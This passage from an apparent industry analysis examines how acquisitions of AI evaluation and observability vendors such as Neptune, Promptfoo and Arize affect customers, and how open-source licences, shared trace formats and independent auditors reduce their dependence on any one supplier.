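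Neptune made software for recording experiments in training AI models, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that more than 60,000 researchers had adopted it. OpenAI, one of its users, bought Neptune because it wanted the technology for its own research. Customers had about three months before the service ended on 6 March 2026, when, according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, all stored data was permanently deleted. A home insurer probably wouldn't have used Neptune, but it could face the same problem with any hosted tool whose new owner wants the technology for itself.

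Promptfoo did much better. OpenAI bought it to improve a product for business customers and agreed to keep developing its free, open-source version (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* confirms that the firm is now part of OpenAI and that its software remains open source. OpenAI also closed its own Evals service and sent the customers to Promptfoo. They can now keep their tests as files on their own computers, so in this respect the purchase left them less dependent on OpenAI's platform.

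The four products bought by other kinds of company have all continued in some form. Galileo is now called Splunk Agent Observability. *Dynatrace Acquires Arize to Expand AI Observability* (Jamison, 2026) says Arize will continue to support both its open-source product, Phoenix, and its paid product, AX. But Dynatrace also plans to build Arize's features into its own products over time, which could later give it less reason to maintain AX separately.

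Seven deals are too few to show that AI developers make bad owners. The buyers' plans explain the outcomes better: Anthropic wanted Humanloop's staff and OpenAI wanted Neptune for internal use, whereas the other buyers wanted something to sell. A customer of a newly acquired specialist therefore has reason to find out what the new owner wants it for. CoreWeave, OpenAI and Dynatrace promised in their announcements to continue the products or expand what they do, but not to hold prices. It is too early to know whether prices will rise, especially for Arize.

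### What open software and shared formats can do

Open-source software gives customers some protection against a new owner. Langfuse, Phoenix and Promptfoo all have open-source versions, so the insurer could keep running its copy if the owner lost interest. Running the software on its own servers would not be enough without an open-source licence. Neptune also wound down its service for customers who did this, and promised them fixes only until the service ended.

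The protection weakens as the software ages, because someone has to update it whenever a developer changes how its models work. Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI agreed to buy it. More than 130,000 programmers used the software each month, so volunteers might take over if OpenAI stopped updating it, but the insurer couldn't count on them to fix a fault before Monday morning.

Shared trace formats make it easier to change suppliers. They give standard names to things like the model, the tool call and the time, so different products can read the same record. Arize's paid product collects traces using two of these standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, according to CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*. If the insurer's agent already produced traces in these formats, the insurer's programmers could send them to another compatible product without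 rewriting the agent. They could also send each trace to two places at once, to keep a copy if one supplier closed.

The formats don't cover everything the insurer would want to move. Its scoring rules, reviewers' comments and alarm settings may exist only in the old product, as Evals customers found. A record can also follow the format and still lack the exclusion clause.

Shared formats may not protect independent suppliers either, because they reduce the value of having a supplier combine records. In the earlier example, suppose a common format cut the competitor's cost of combining three developers' records from $25,000 to $10,000, and the cost of each outside connection from $2,000 to $500. Built-in tools would then cost $40,000 and the independent tool $41,500. The competitor would save money with either option, but the independent supplier might lose the sale.

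### Which tools need an outsider

Review checkpoints are the easiest tools for developers and platform companies to build into their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and HubSpot already include them, and checkpoints work best inside the software that carries out the action. An independent firm can still sell better screens for reviewers or help choose which claims reviewers should see.

Suppliers of observability software are also being bought, so far mainly by companies that sell databases, monitoring and computing power. Who owns the supplier matters little to an engineer trying to find out why an agent keeps crashing, but it matters more if the supplier's copy of the records is supposed to settle a dispute. A database company might be a suitable neutral record-keeper in a dispute between an insurer and OpenAI, but OpenAI would not be, because it is a party to the dispute.

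Large vendors may or may not displace independent suppliers of governance platforms. Microsoft already has records of a company's employees and software, so it can build a register cheaply. A specialist may be better at turning different countries' laws into tasks, and its register can cover systems that Microsoft can't see.

Comparing models for a purchase and auditing a system both require an outsider, because the customer is paying partly for a supplier with no stake in the result. OpenAI could buy an audit firm and keep its staff and methods, but the firm's reports on OpenAI's models would no longer be independent audits. Large companies therefore can't absorb this work as easily as they absorb software. They can still reduce demand for it by offering free test results that buyers consider good enough.
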